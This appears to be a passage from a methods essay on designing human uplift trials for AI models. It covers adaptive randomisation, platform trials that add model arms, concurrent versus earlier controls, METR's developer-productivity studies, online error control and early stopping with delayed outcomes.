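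Nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the internet-only arm, but there was no sign that it changed the effect of access to models. Enrolling people with high scores might therefore raise the completion rate enough for a trial to work, without making the models any more helpful. It would also make the participants even less representative of ordinary novices.

Selecting a group at an interim look also biases the estimate of its gain upward. Suppose two equally large groups both gain the planned 21.6 points, and the first cohort includes 19 people per arm from each. If the team selects whichever group looks better, the interim estimate for that group will be about 8 points too high on average. Adding 38 new people per arm from the same group reduces the bias in the estimate pooled across both cohorts to about 3 points.

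The simplest remedy is to base the claim on the second cohort alone. A combination test can use both cohorts if the first cohort's p-value is corrected for the choice between two groups. The team also needs to measure AI skill before randomisation and fix the cutoff in the protocol. A short test at the end of a training course like Active Site's would work.

### Sending more people to the better arm

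In response-adaptive randomisation, each new participant is more likely to be assigned to the arm that has done better so far. The usual argument for this is that fewer patients receive the worse treatment. Like the ethical case for stopping early, that argument carries little weight in an uplift study.

Response-adaptive randomisation doesn't reduce the number of participants needed either. Comparing two arms requires precise estimates for both, so moving people from one arm to the other soon loses more precision than it adds. The table shows the total number of people needed to detect the uplift Hong and colleagues planned for, with 90% power and a fixed share of people in each arm.

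| Share of people in the arm with models | Total people needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 146 |
| 56% | 143 |
| 67% | 151 |
| 75% | 172 |
| 80% | 196 |

The best possible split between arms needs three fewer participants than equal randomization. An adaptive rule that strongly favors the leading arm would make the split more uneven than that and need a larger trial than equal randomization would.

Response-adaptive randomisation is also vulnerable to time trends. Suppose a model gives no uplift, but later recruits are better at finding and using information, so the success rate rises from 20% to 40% in both arms. The first 100 people are split equally. By chance, the model arm is then slightly ahead, so the team assigns 80 of the next 100 people to it. If outcomes from then on match the expected rates, the results would be:

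| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 people | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Next 100 people | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Total | 18 of 70 (26%) | 43 of 130 (33%) |

The totals show an uplift of about 7 points, although the model gives none. The arm with models looks better mainly because more of its participants arrived late, when everyone was doing better. If the control arm had been ahead at first, the bias would have gone the other way. Averaged over both possibilities, an unadjusted test with a nominal alpha of 0.05 would falsely show uplift about 20% of the time. Without the trend, the rate under the same rule would be about 5%.

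Model improvements cause a related problem. Suppose 20% of controls succeed throughout, while a new release raises the success rate with models from 20% to 40% halfway through. The uplift is 0 points in the first half and 20 in the second, an average of 10. With the same allocation, the unadjusted estimate is 12 points, because the arm with models has more people from the second half than from the first. The current-access effect would then depend on the allocation rule as well as on the models.

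The basic remedy is to compare people only with others who enrolled in the same period. In the first example, the difference is 2 points in the first period, because of a single lucky success, and zero in the second. A weighted average of the two is therefore at most 2 points instead of 7. Researchers can enrol people in blocks, keep the allocation fixed within each block, and stratify the final analysis by block. This removes the bias, but blocks with uneven arms still provide less information. The second block, with 80 people in one arm and 20 in the other, provides 64% as much as an equal split would.

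Researchers can also use a re-randomisation test. They keep the order of participants and their outcomes fixed, rerun the allocation algorithm thousands of times, and count how often it produces a difference at least as large as the one observed. E20 accepts this as a way to handle time trends but notes that the trial may have less power than one with fixed allocation. It also describes a compromise in which the allocation ratio changes at only one or a few interim analyses and a combination test combines the results from each stage.

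Adaptive allocation is also hard to carry out in uplift trials. If a task takes eight weeks, the algorithm has no outcomes to use until the first participants finish, and by then the team may have enrolled most of the others. Staff can also infer from a change in the ratio which arm is ahead. At Active Site, participants in the two arms worked in separate rooms, so staff would have noticed one room filling faster.

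Equal allocation is therefore better for comparing one model with the internet alone. Adaptive allocation is more useful when a trial tests several models, but comparisons with a shared control arm carry the same risk from time trends.

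## Adding or replacing a model during a trial

A trial can continue after a new model is released. In a platform trial, researchers can add the new model as another arm, close the arm of a model that no longer matters, and keep enrolling controls throughout. None of the uplift studies described so far used this design, so the closest evidence comes from medicine.

### How STAMPEDE added and dropped treatments

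STAMPEDE, a British-led trial for men starting long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer, began in 2005. Its control arm received standard treatment, and five other arms added one or two drugs to it. The investigators assigned two men to the control arm for every one in each of the other arms. A larger control arm makes sense because every comparison uses it. If $K$ arms share a control arm and outcomes are about equally variable in all of them, the best control arm is $\sqrt K$ times as large as each of the others, or about 2.2 times for five arms.

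The trial was also multi-stage, so each arm had to pass a series of interim analyses to stay open. The investigators based these on failure-free survival, which gives results sooner than overall survival. They compared arms using a hazard ratio, the rate of failure with the added treatment divided by the rate without it. To continue, an arm needed a ratio below 1.00 at the first analysis, 0.92 at the second and 0.89 at the third.

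At the second analysis, in 2011, the arm with the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.20). The investigators stopped enrolling men in both arms that included celecoxib. Later that year they opened an arm for a newer drug, abiraterone, and by January 2014 had assigned 960 men to it and 957 to the control arm. In the analysis published in 2017, 184 men in the abiraterone arm and 262 in the control arm had died, a hazard ratio for death of 0.63.

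That analysis left out all the men who had joined the control arm in the roughly six years before the abiraterone arm opened. The control treatment also changed. After STAMPEDE showed that docetaxel, one of the first treatments it tested, lengthened survival, the investigators allowed doctors to give it to men in the control arm.

### Models as arms

In an uplift study, the same design would work as follows:

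1. The researchers write one protocol that fixes the task, the eligibility rules, the primary outcome and the control condition for every model they will test.
2. They open the trial with a control arm and at least one frozen model.
3. When a release meets the protocol's entry rule, they open an arm for it. New participants can then be assigned to it, while people already in the trial keep the model they started with.
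4. At each planned look, they compare every model with the controls who enrolled while its arm was open. They close an arm if its result crosses a boundary for uplift or futility, if the provider withdraws the model, or if the arm is full.
5. The control arm stays open for the next model.

The rule for admitting new models to a trial has to be selective. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November alone, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models. A top rank on a capability index is easy to check but is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Kelly Hong tried them on tasks from the institute's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

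Of the eight releases, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 would make an unusually informative pair. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to verified organisations. If a platform randomised people between the two, the difference in results between the groups would show how much uplift the safeguards remove. Keeping the models available should be manageable, because Fable 5.2's earliest retirement date is 9 November 2027, a year after release.

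A platform saves participants only while its arms overlap. Suppose a laboratory has 153 places, roughly what Active Site had. Each person occupies a place for eight weeks and is replaced when they finish. The control success rate is 20%, and each arm needs 86 people to detect an increase to 40%. The next table shows what happens if the laboratory divides new participants equally among the control arm and one, two or three open model arms.

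| Models open at once | People needed per model, including its share of controls | Weeks from opening an arm to its last outcome | Average time between finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 17 | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 129 | 21 to 22 | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 115 | 26 | 6 weeks |

The laboratory tests 50% more models a year with three open at once than with one, but each result takes nine weeks longer because the arms share the same places. A platform trial therefore suits a laboratory that wants a continuing record of many models. If a developer is waiting for a result on one particular model, the laboratory should give that model all its places.

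### Controls from an earlier period

A platform trial that has run for a year has many more control participants than it needs to evaluate any single model. Those who enrolled while a model's arm was open are that model's concurrent controls. The rest are non-concurrent controls, and statisticians disagree about whether to use them.

Suppose a trial enrols 100 controls early and 100 late, and the laboratory adds a new model in the late period. The late controls do better than the early ones on the same task, perhaps because search engines have improved or staff have become better at explaining the objectives.

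| | Controls | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 10 of 100 (10%) | Not yet open |
| Late period | 20 of 100 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Both periods | 30 of 200 (15%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The model appears to add 10 percentage points when compared with all 200 controls, but it adds 5 when compared with the 100 concurrent controls. The other 5 points come from the change over time. The first comparison has a z of 2.1, above the one-sided threshold of 1.645, and the second has a z of 0.8. If the new model gave no uplift and 20% of its users succeeded, a team that pooled the controls would still declare uplift nearly 30% of the time.

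The bias can also go the other way. If late controls did worse than early ones, perhaps because the most capable recruits no longer wanted to work without AI, pooling would understate a model's uplift, which is the more dangerous mistake in a misuse study.

Supporters of non-concurrent controls point out that excluding these controls discards data that participants worked hard to produce. If success rates were stable, adding the 100 early controls would make the comparison about as precise as a trial with 133 people in each arm. Reaching that precision by recruiting more people would take much more participant time in a study where each person spends eight weeks in a laboratory.

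A team cannot safely get this benefit by testing for a trend and pooling the controls if it finds none. With 100 people in each period, a two-sided test at the 5% level would miss a rise from 10% to 20% about half the time. The team would then pool the controls despite a real trend, which is when pooling does harm.

Drug regulators generally prefer concurrent controls for the main comparison, and uplift researchers have more reason than most to do the same. Conditions outside an AI study can change in a week, for example when a search engine starts putting better AI answers above its results, whereas those outside a prostate cancer trial change over years.

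### Adjusting for a trend

A regression model can use the early controls without simply pooling them. The researchers divide the trial into periods, starting a new one whenever an arm opens or closes, and fit

$$\log\frac{p_{a,s}}{1-p_{a,s}}=\mu+\theta_a+\tau_s.$$

Here $p_{a,s}$ is the success rate of arm $a$ in period $s$, $\theta_a$ is the effect of that arm's model (zero for controls), and $\tau_s$ is the effect of the period. The crucial assumption is that whatever made people do better in later periods helped every arm equally, which is why $\tau_s$ has no subscript for the arm.

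If the trial contains only controls and the new model, the adjustment gains nothing. Nobody used the new model in the early period, so the early controls serve only to estimate that period's effect. The early controls help when an older model has an arm in both periods, because that arm links the two periods.

The old model's results let researchers use early controls to help estimate the late control rate. For example, in the early period, 10% of controls and 18% of people with the old model succeed, an uplift of 8 percentage points. In the late period, 28% succeed with the old model, so if its uplift is still 8 points, the late control rate should be 20%. Researchers can average this indirect estimate with the rate observed in the late controls. If each group has 100 people and the groups are about equally variable, the indirect estimate has three times the variance of the direct one because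 it combines three success rates. The most precise weighted average therefore gives the indirect estimate a quarter of the weight. Together, the early controls and the old model's results add about as much precision as 33 extra late controls.

This modest gain depends on the old model's uplift staying at 8 points. The table shows what happens if that uplift changes. In every row, 20% of late controls and 25% of people with the new model succeed, so the new model's true uplift is 5 points.

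| Late success rate with the old model | Late control rate it implies | Combined estimate of control rate | Estimated uplift of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 20% | 20% | 5 points |
| 22% | 14% | 18.5% | 6.5 points |
| 35% | 27% | 21.8% | 3.3 points |

In the second row, controls have caught up with the old model's users, which could happen if ordinary search now provides what the chatbot used to add. In the third, people have become better at using AI, which helps only participants who have a model. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described both kinds of change, so equal trends are a poor default assumption for an uplift study. A silent update to the old model would also make the trends unequal, so a platform using this method has to keep at least one old model frozen.

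The adjusted result also depends on the scale used to measure the trend. The rise from 10% to 20% among controls multiplies their odds of success by 2.25. The same 10-point increase would raise the success rate of the old model's users from 18% to 28%, while the same proportional increase in odds would raise it to 33%. The trend can be equal in both groups on only one of these scales. Researchers could reasonably report the concurrent comparison as the primary analysis and the adjusted result as a secondary one.

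### Controls who will not work without AI

Concurrent controls are available only if people still agree to be controls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with experienced open-source software developers. In its first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI tools (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). It began a second study in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable.

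The second study included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

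More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals, but METR attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI.

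Randomisation cannot correct this kind of selection, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomised. Suppose AI reduces completion time by 5% on 60 tasks and by 30% on another 40, an average of 15%. If developers hold back half of the second group, the study measures an average reduction of about 11%. That is a fair estimate for the tasks they submitted, but too low for their work as a whole.

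Refusal after randomisation is worse because it makes even the comparison among submitted tasks unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

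METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but how much larger is mostly guesswork. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a later reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of about 20% instead of about 6%, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to lean towards high values.

Novices in a biology laboratory give up less as controls, since they aren't losing a tool they already rely on for that work. But each year fewer recruits will be used to learning without a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues count the choice of controls among the problems that older trials also had but whose usual remedies are inadequate for language models. The problem grows as a platform trial continues. Controls recruited in 2027 may be a more unusual group than those recruited in 2025, which is another reason not to pool them.

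METR's possible remedies include shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. METR also considers assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the study would have less power. For a platform, shorter tasks and higher pay look most useful. Recruiters should also ask people to accept either arm before randomisation, and count those who refuse.

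### Comparing one model with another

If nobody is willing to work without AI, researchers can give everyone a model and vary which one. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud piloted this in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

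People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times. This ratio applies to one level of performance on one task, and could differ for another target. It is based on active human time, so making people wait while the model works wouldn't lower it. METR classes the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

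Both groups in this design get an AI model, so participants have less reason to refuse or drop out. Because the task is fixed, they also can't hold back work they would hate to do by hand. The comparison is also of practical use because it shows how much better the newer model is for the people using it.

It cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Each row of the following table assumes a different time for an unaided person to reach the same level of performance, and every row is consistent with the pilot's ratio of 1.8.

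| Hours needed without AI | Speed-up from Opus 4.6 | Speed-up from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

Both models slow people down in the first row and help them enormously in the last. This difference is serious for a misuse decision, because a threshold for safeguards is normally defined relative to what a person could do without the model. If 40% of people succeed with a new model and 30% with an old one, the new model might have raised success from 10% or from 30%, and only a control arm could show which.

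A trial can measure the first model against no AI and then compare each later model with its predecessor. The speed-ups multiply, so a speed-up of 1.2 followed by one of 1.8 would imply about 2.2 over no AI. But the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a 95% interval that runs from its estimate divided by 1.34 to its estimate multiplied by 1.34, that factor grows to 1.8 after four comparisons in a row. The method also assumes that the tasks and the kind of people stay the same from one comparison to the next.

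A platform could compare models directly most of the time and reopen a no-AI arm every few releases. Each time, the controls would be concurrent with at least one model, and error from chaining the comparisons could build up only over the releases in between. Even a direct comparison can be out of date by the time it is published. When METR published its pilot, Anthropic had already followed Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2.

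### Better advice is not measured uplift

Researchers can compare old and new models much more cheaply by checking the advice they give. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the laboratory notebooks of participants in the Active Site trial and their conversations with the models. It concluded that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions much less well.

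The most detailed results are for a planning step in molecular cloning, which participants did on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as requesting the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested a mix of correct and incorrect options and then used the incorrect ones, so they recoded each person by the materials used in that person's last attempt.

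| People in the arm with models | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials and method | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded at molecular cloning | 12 | 41% |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people with a sound plan succeeded (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The new coding counts only 29 people as having a sound plan, which raises the success rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the models' mistakes may have caused part of the trial's low uplift, and that studies with newer models could find more uplift.

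Any forecast from this result is uncertain because people who chose badly may also have been less skilled in the laboratory, a possibility that Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. If a 2026 model had given all 60 people a sound plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, raising the cloning rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. If the 31 people with a corrected plan had been only half as likely to succeed as the others, the rate would have been 24%.

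Even 32% would be a forecast of success at one task, not a measured effect. A novice has to think to ask the question, give the model enough detail, believe the answer and follow it. If a new model gives a different first answer, the rest of the conversation changes too, so an old transcript cannot show what the person would have done next. Cloning was only one of the three core tasks, and virus production, where 18% of people with models succeeded, would still have limited the completion rate.

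The recoded figures cover only the arm with models. To estimate uplift, researchers would also need to know how often controls made the same planning mistakes, and how often controls in 2026, with a better search engine, would still make them.

The reanalysis is more useful for choosing which models to test. It identifies an obstacle that newer models appear to have removed, which is good evidence that the 2025 null result is now a poor guide to those models. A platform trial could give each new model the questions that earlier models failed, and open an arm for the first model that answers nearly all of them correctly. The trial would then test whether the better answers helped participants.

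### A platform or a separate trial for each release

Developers already evaluate models release by release, and laws such as New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require them to report safety evaluations publicly. These evaluations have to be quick. For the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model before its September release, and used five tasks to judge whether it might dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research. The tasks tested the model's capabilities and did not compare people working with and without it, and METR describes the evaluation as preliminary. An eight-week laboratory task would not fit into 10 business days, even as part of a platform trial.

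*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a short human study that would be repeated with each new model. Engineers would be paid to do a fixed set of about 50 tasks using the model. If the tasks take an hour each on average, the post estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per release, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a field such as cybersecurity. The researchers would estimate how long each task takes without AI instead of measuring it, for example 80 hours for writing a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript.

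Calculating each model's speed-up from an estimate of the unaided time would track improvement between models well, but it would be a weak measure of uplift. If the researchers overestimate the unaided time by a factor of two, every model's calculated speed-up will be twice its true value. The error cancels when they divide one model's speed-up by another's, so it doesn't change the models' ranking. The engineers must be new to the tasks each time, or gains from practice will be mistaken for improvement in the models.

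Small separate trials are also hard to compare, because each has its own participants, staff and setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if effects vary between populations as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's first developer study could find anything from a 55% reduction in task time to a 193% increase, with no change in the AI tools. The range depends on an assumption borrowed from other fields, but it shows that a difference between two trials could easily have nothing to do with the models.

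A platform avoids much of this because its models share one protocol and can be compared directly. Suppose two models each raise success from 20% to 40%, and every group has 86 people. If each model has its own trial, the difference between their uplifts has a standard error of 9.6 percentage points, ignoring any differences in setting between the trials. If both models are arms of one platform at the same time, researchers can compare them without using the controls, and the standard error is 7.5 points.

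But a platform needs a permanent laboratory, years of funding and a task that stays useful as models improve. If the task proves too hard, as it did at Active Site, the problem affects every arm. With separate trials, the next trial can correct the mistake, and results from several laboratories are less likely to share a hidden flaw. It is sensible to run separate pilots until a task gives a reasonable success rate in the control group, and only then build a platform around it.

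### Errors across a stream of tests

A platform that tests one model after another will eventually produce a false positive. If ten models give no uplift and each is tested at an alpha of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% with separate control arms and about 25% with a single shared control arm of the same size as each model's arm. The average number of false positives is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared control they tend to occur together, because a control arm that does badly by chance makes every model look better. A laboratory that finds uplift from three models at once should check whether its controls did unusually badly.

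Correcting for ten tests is easy if the researchers know there will be ten. On a platform, nobody knows how many models will come. Online error control handles this by setting the alpha for each test from the tests that came before it. The simplest version divides a fixed total among an endless series:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\alpha}{i(i+1)}$$

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the chance of even one false positive cannot exceed alpha. If an arm has several looks, its spending function may use at most $\alpha_i$ in total. However, each new model faces a stricter test, so a rise would be hardest to detect for the newest model, which is usually the one people care about most. To detect a rise from 20% to 40% with 90% power, the first model would need 106 people per arm, the second 136 and the tenth 212.

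A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the models declared to give uplift. Under the LOND rule, developed by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, the laboratory multiplies $\alpha_i$ by one more than the number of discoveries so far. If two of the first four models gave significant uplift, the fifth is tested at 0.005 instead of its basic allowance of 0.0017. When arms overlap, the laboratory can count only the discoveries made by the time it sets the new arm's allowance. With e-values, the guarantee holds even though the arms share controls. The threshold is then one divided by the allowance, so the fifth model would need an e-value of 200.

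Some statisticians see no need to correct for testing more than one model. Nobody adjusts a drug trial because another company tested a different drug last year, so it seems odd to apply a stricter alpha to two models because they share a laboratory. This argument is persuasive when each result informs only the decision about its own model. A developer choosing safeguards for one release needs to know about that release, and a stricter alpha would make the trial more likely to miss real uplift.

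The argument is weaker when a laboratory publishes a running list of models that give uplift, or when regulators apply a positive result to every later model. One false positive could then affect years of decisions. A platform can serve both uses by testing each model at 0.05 for its own release decision and adding a model to the public list only if it also passes the false-discovery rule. The protocol should state both thresholds before the first arm opens. The laboratory should also publish the number of models it has tested, including those whose arms it closed early.

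## What early stopping saves and what it costs

Stopping at an interim look reduces enrolment only if recruitment is still under way when the interim results come in. In a trial that enrols 150 people at 10 a week, recruitment lasts 15 weeks. If each person has eight weeks to finish the task, the first 75 outcomes are complete at week 15.5, after the last person has joined, so stopping then saves no enrolment. If the task takes two days, the first 75 outcomes are complete at week 7.8, when 78 people have joined. Stopping then avoids enrolling the other 72, almost half the planned total.

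### People still in progress

Statisticians call people who have joined a trial but have no outcome yet pipeline participants. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, calculate their number under steady recruitment as

$$\tilde n=\frac{n_{\max}}{t_{\max}}\,m,$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the planned enrolment, $t_{\max}$ is the length of recruitment and $m$ is the time from joining to outcome. The number cannot exceed the places left to fill. The table applies the formula to the trial of 150 people, with one look after 75 outcomes.

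| Time from joining to outcome | Delay as a share of recruitment | Week of the look | People enrolled by then | Enrolment saved if the trial stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 7.8 | 78 | 72 |
| 2 weeks | 13% | 9.5 | 95 | 55 |
| 4 weeks | 27% | 11.5 | 115 | 35 |
| 8 weeks | 53% | 15.5 | 150 | 0 |

The average saving is much smaller than the savings in the last column because most trials don't stop at the interim look. With O'Brien-Fleming-type spending and the uplift that Active Site planned for, the chance of stopping halfway is 31%, so the average saving is 22 people when outcomes take two days and 11 when they take four weeks.

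Mukherjee and colleagues found that a delay longer than about a quarter of the recruitment period removes at least half of the expected saving in participants. This loss grows faster if recruitment speeds up during the trial, as it often does when new sites open. When the delay is long, a trial loses less of the saving if it has a later first look and fewer looks.

A long delay in measuring outcomes can make a sequential trial larger than a fixed one. Mukherjee and colleagues examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to recruit 220 people in seven months and measure the outcome after 24 weeks. They assumed three analyses with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, because the trial's registration did not give these details. By the first analysis, after 74 outcomes, the other 146 people would already have joined. The trial would therefore recruit all 220 people even if it stopped early, while a trial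 with a single analysis would have needed 214.

Stopping can still save time. In the eight-week example, the halfway result arrives in week 15.5 and the final result in week 23, so a team that acts on the halfway result gains 7.5 weeks, even though it has already enrolled everyone. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sequential designs finish sooner on average, regardless of the delay, but they count the trial as finished at the interim analysis. If the team waits for the 75 people in progress, it still gets its answer in week 23.

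A team could instead pause recruitment after 75 people until their outcomes are known. Stopping then would save half the enrolment, but a trial that continued would last 31 weeks instead of 23. Recruiting more slowly also lengthens the trial. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) cites a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome at 12 weeks instead of 26 would cut the number of participants awaiting outcomes from 208 to 48. For an uplift study, shortening the task is better than slowing recruitment, which gives the tested model more time to go out of date.

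Time spent on scoring and data checks also counts as delay. *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* notes that an administrative delay reduces an adaptive trial's efficiency in the same way as a slow outcome does. If a two-day task takes four weeks to score, the trial belongs near the third row of the table.

### Designs that plan for late results

When a trial stops early, results from participants who haven't yet finished can contradict the decision to stop. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* described this problem in 1978. Hampson and Jennison give the example of a trial that stops with a z of 2.4, above its boundary of 2.3, but whose z falls to 2.1 after the remaining 16 or so results arrive. An ordinary group-sequential design has no rule for deciding whether that trial succeeded.

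Their solution separates the decision to stop enrolling from the test for an effect:

1. At the interim look, the team continues enrolling if z lies between a lower and an upper boundary.
2. If z is outside them, the team stops enrolling permanently and lets everyone in progress finish.
3. The team then tests all the data against a separate critical value, which it calculated using the expected number of people in progress.

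One way to choose that critical value is to balance the two kinds of reversal. Let $Z_1$ be the interim statistic and $\tilde Z_1$ the statistic after the late results have arrived. If $l$ and $u$ are the boundaries for stopping enrolment, the critical value $d$ satisfies, when there is no uplift,

$$\Pr(Z_1\ge u,\;\tilde Z_1<d)=\Pr(Z_1\le l,\;\tilde Z_1\ge d).$$

Late results then remove as many false positives, by weakening promising findings, as they add by strengthening poor ones, so the stage uses exactly its allotted alpha.

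In the trial with two-week outcomes, 75 outcomes are known at the look and 20 people are in progress. If the team stops enrolling when z is above 2.54 or below zero, $d$ is about 1.40. It can be lower than the 1.645 of an ordinary one-sided test because nearly every trial that passes it has already had a z above 2.54. Hampson and Jennison expected some people to object to such low values, and found that forbidding any value below the ordinary threshold made little difference to the expected sample size.

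Late results seldom change the conclusion, but they are a useful check on borderline cases. In Hampson and Jennison's two-stage designs with a delay equal to 30% of the recruitment period, late results reverse the conclusion in fewer than 2% of trials, whether the treatment has no effect or the planned one. But when a trial only just reaches the upper boundary, they overturn the finding more than half the time if the treatment has no effect, and only 4% of the time if it has the planned effect.

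Planning for late results does not recover most of the lost savings. In Hampson and Jennison's example of a cholesterol drug, a fixed trial needs 86 people. With immediate outcomes, the best three-stage design averages about 70 people at the effect size for which it runs longest. With a four-week delay and 24 weeks of recruitment, the average rises to about 78, which halves the saving.

Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024) compared these designs with standard ones in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*. They found only marginal differences in overall performance and concluded that practical considerations can decide between them. An uplift team could therefore choose the design its staff can run most reliably, provided the protocol states whether participants who are partway through will finish and how their results will count.

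Two refinements are relevant when a model is about to be replaced. First, Hampson and Jennison also derive designs that value a quick decision as well as a small sample. These designs reach a conclusion immediately if the interim result is extreme, and wait for participants who haven't finished only if it is closer to the boundary. Second, the team can use participants' progress on intermediate steps, as some futility rules do. Hampson and Jennison show that an early outcome recovers some of the lost efficiency if it is correlated with the final one. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* (Baayen, Blanche and colleagues) is a tutorial for trials that measure people repeatedly.

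### One batch or several cohorts

All participants at Active Site started together, so stopping after 20 of the 39 sessions would not have reduced enrolment. It would have saved at most about 11,600 hours of participants' time and the pay for those hours. The actual saving would have been smaller, because participants had agreed to be available for the whole study and were due a bonus for completing it, and a fair protocol would compensate them for stopping early. Stopping then would also have left no data on RNA quantification, which Hong and colleagues did not open to participants until session 23.

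Early stopping could have reduced enrolment only if the team had started people at different times. The next table shows three schedules for 153 people who each take part for eight weeks, assuming staff score each cohort's work immediately.

| Schedule | Laboratory places needed | Last outcome | People enrolled when the first outcomes are complete | Most enrolment that stopping can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
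| Everyone together | 153 | Week 8 | 153 | 0 |
| A cohort of 51 every four weeks | 102 | Week 16 | 102 | 51 |
| Three cohorts of 51, one after another | 51 | Week 24 | 51 | 102 |

Three successive cohorts allow useful interim analyses in weeks 8 and 16, but stopping at week 8 requires very strong evidence. With O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, the critical z at that point is about 3.2. If 5 of 25 controls succeed, at least 17 of 26 people with model access would have to succeed for the trial to stop.

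At Active Site's planned success rates, the trial would stop after the first cohort about 7% of the time and after the second about 53% of the time. On average, it would enrol 119 people and last 19 weeks. If the models gave no uplift and the team stopped whenever the model arm was behind at an interim analysis, the trial would enrol about 95 people and last about 15 weeks on average.

These averages are much longer than the eight weeks of a single batch. A laboratory with 153 places therefore gets its answer sooner, on average, by filling them all at once. Even if the first cohort settles the question, the cohort trial takes just as long as the single batch. If the laboratory has only 51 places, the full trial takes 24 weeks, and an early look can only shorten it.

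Epoch AI found that a model stays in the lead for a median of seven weeks, so the leading model will probably change about three times in 24 weeks. At the rate Epoch AI measured, its capabilities index would rise by about 6.5 points in that time, compared with 2 in eight weeks. A team that kept the original model throughout would have a result that applies to a single model, but that model would be several releases old. If the team let participants switch to new models, each cohort would receive a different treatment.

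Reviewing the results also takes time. If scoring, analysis and a committee meeting take two weeks after each of the first two cohorts, waiting for both decisions leaves the laboratory empty for a total of four weeks and extends the trial to as many as 28 weeks. If the laboratory instead starts the next cohort before the decision, any decision to stop will come after another 51 people have begun.

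Using fewer participants may not save money. At the planned rates, the successive cohorts use 34 fewer people than the single batch, which saves about 5,300 hours of participants' time in the laboratory. But the successive cohorts take longer to run, and if five staff roles have to be filled whatever the size of a cohort, they need about 2,100 more hours of staff time on average. Ignoring materials and rent, they cost less than the single batch only if an hour of staff time costs under two and a half times as much as an hour of a participant's time.

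### What each interim look requires

Active Site already had some of the arrangements a sequential trial needs, mainly because its investigators wanted to stay blind to the arms. The table lists these alongside the additional requirements of three successive cohorts.

| Item | Active Site's arrangement | What successive cohorts with looks would add |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring committee | An advisory board, and a blinded committee of three that judged attendance | An independent committee that sees the arms and meets after each cohort |
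| Unblinded statistician | An independent statistician ran the randomisation | Someone outside the study team analyses each cohort by arm |
| Scoring | Staff mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches | Complete scores within days of each cohort's last session |
| Simulations | Simulations based on pilot work set the sample size | Simulations of the stopping rules under a range of success rates |
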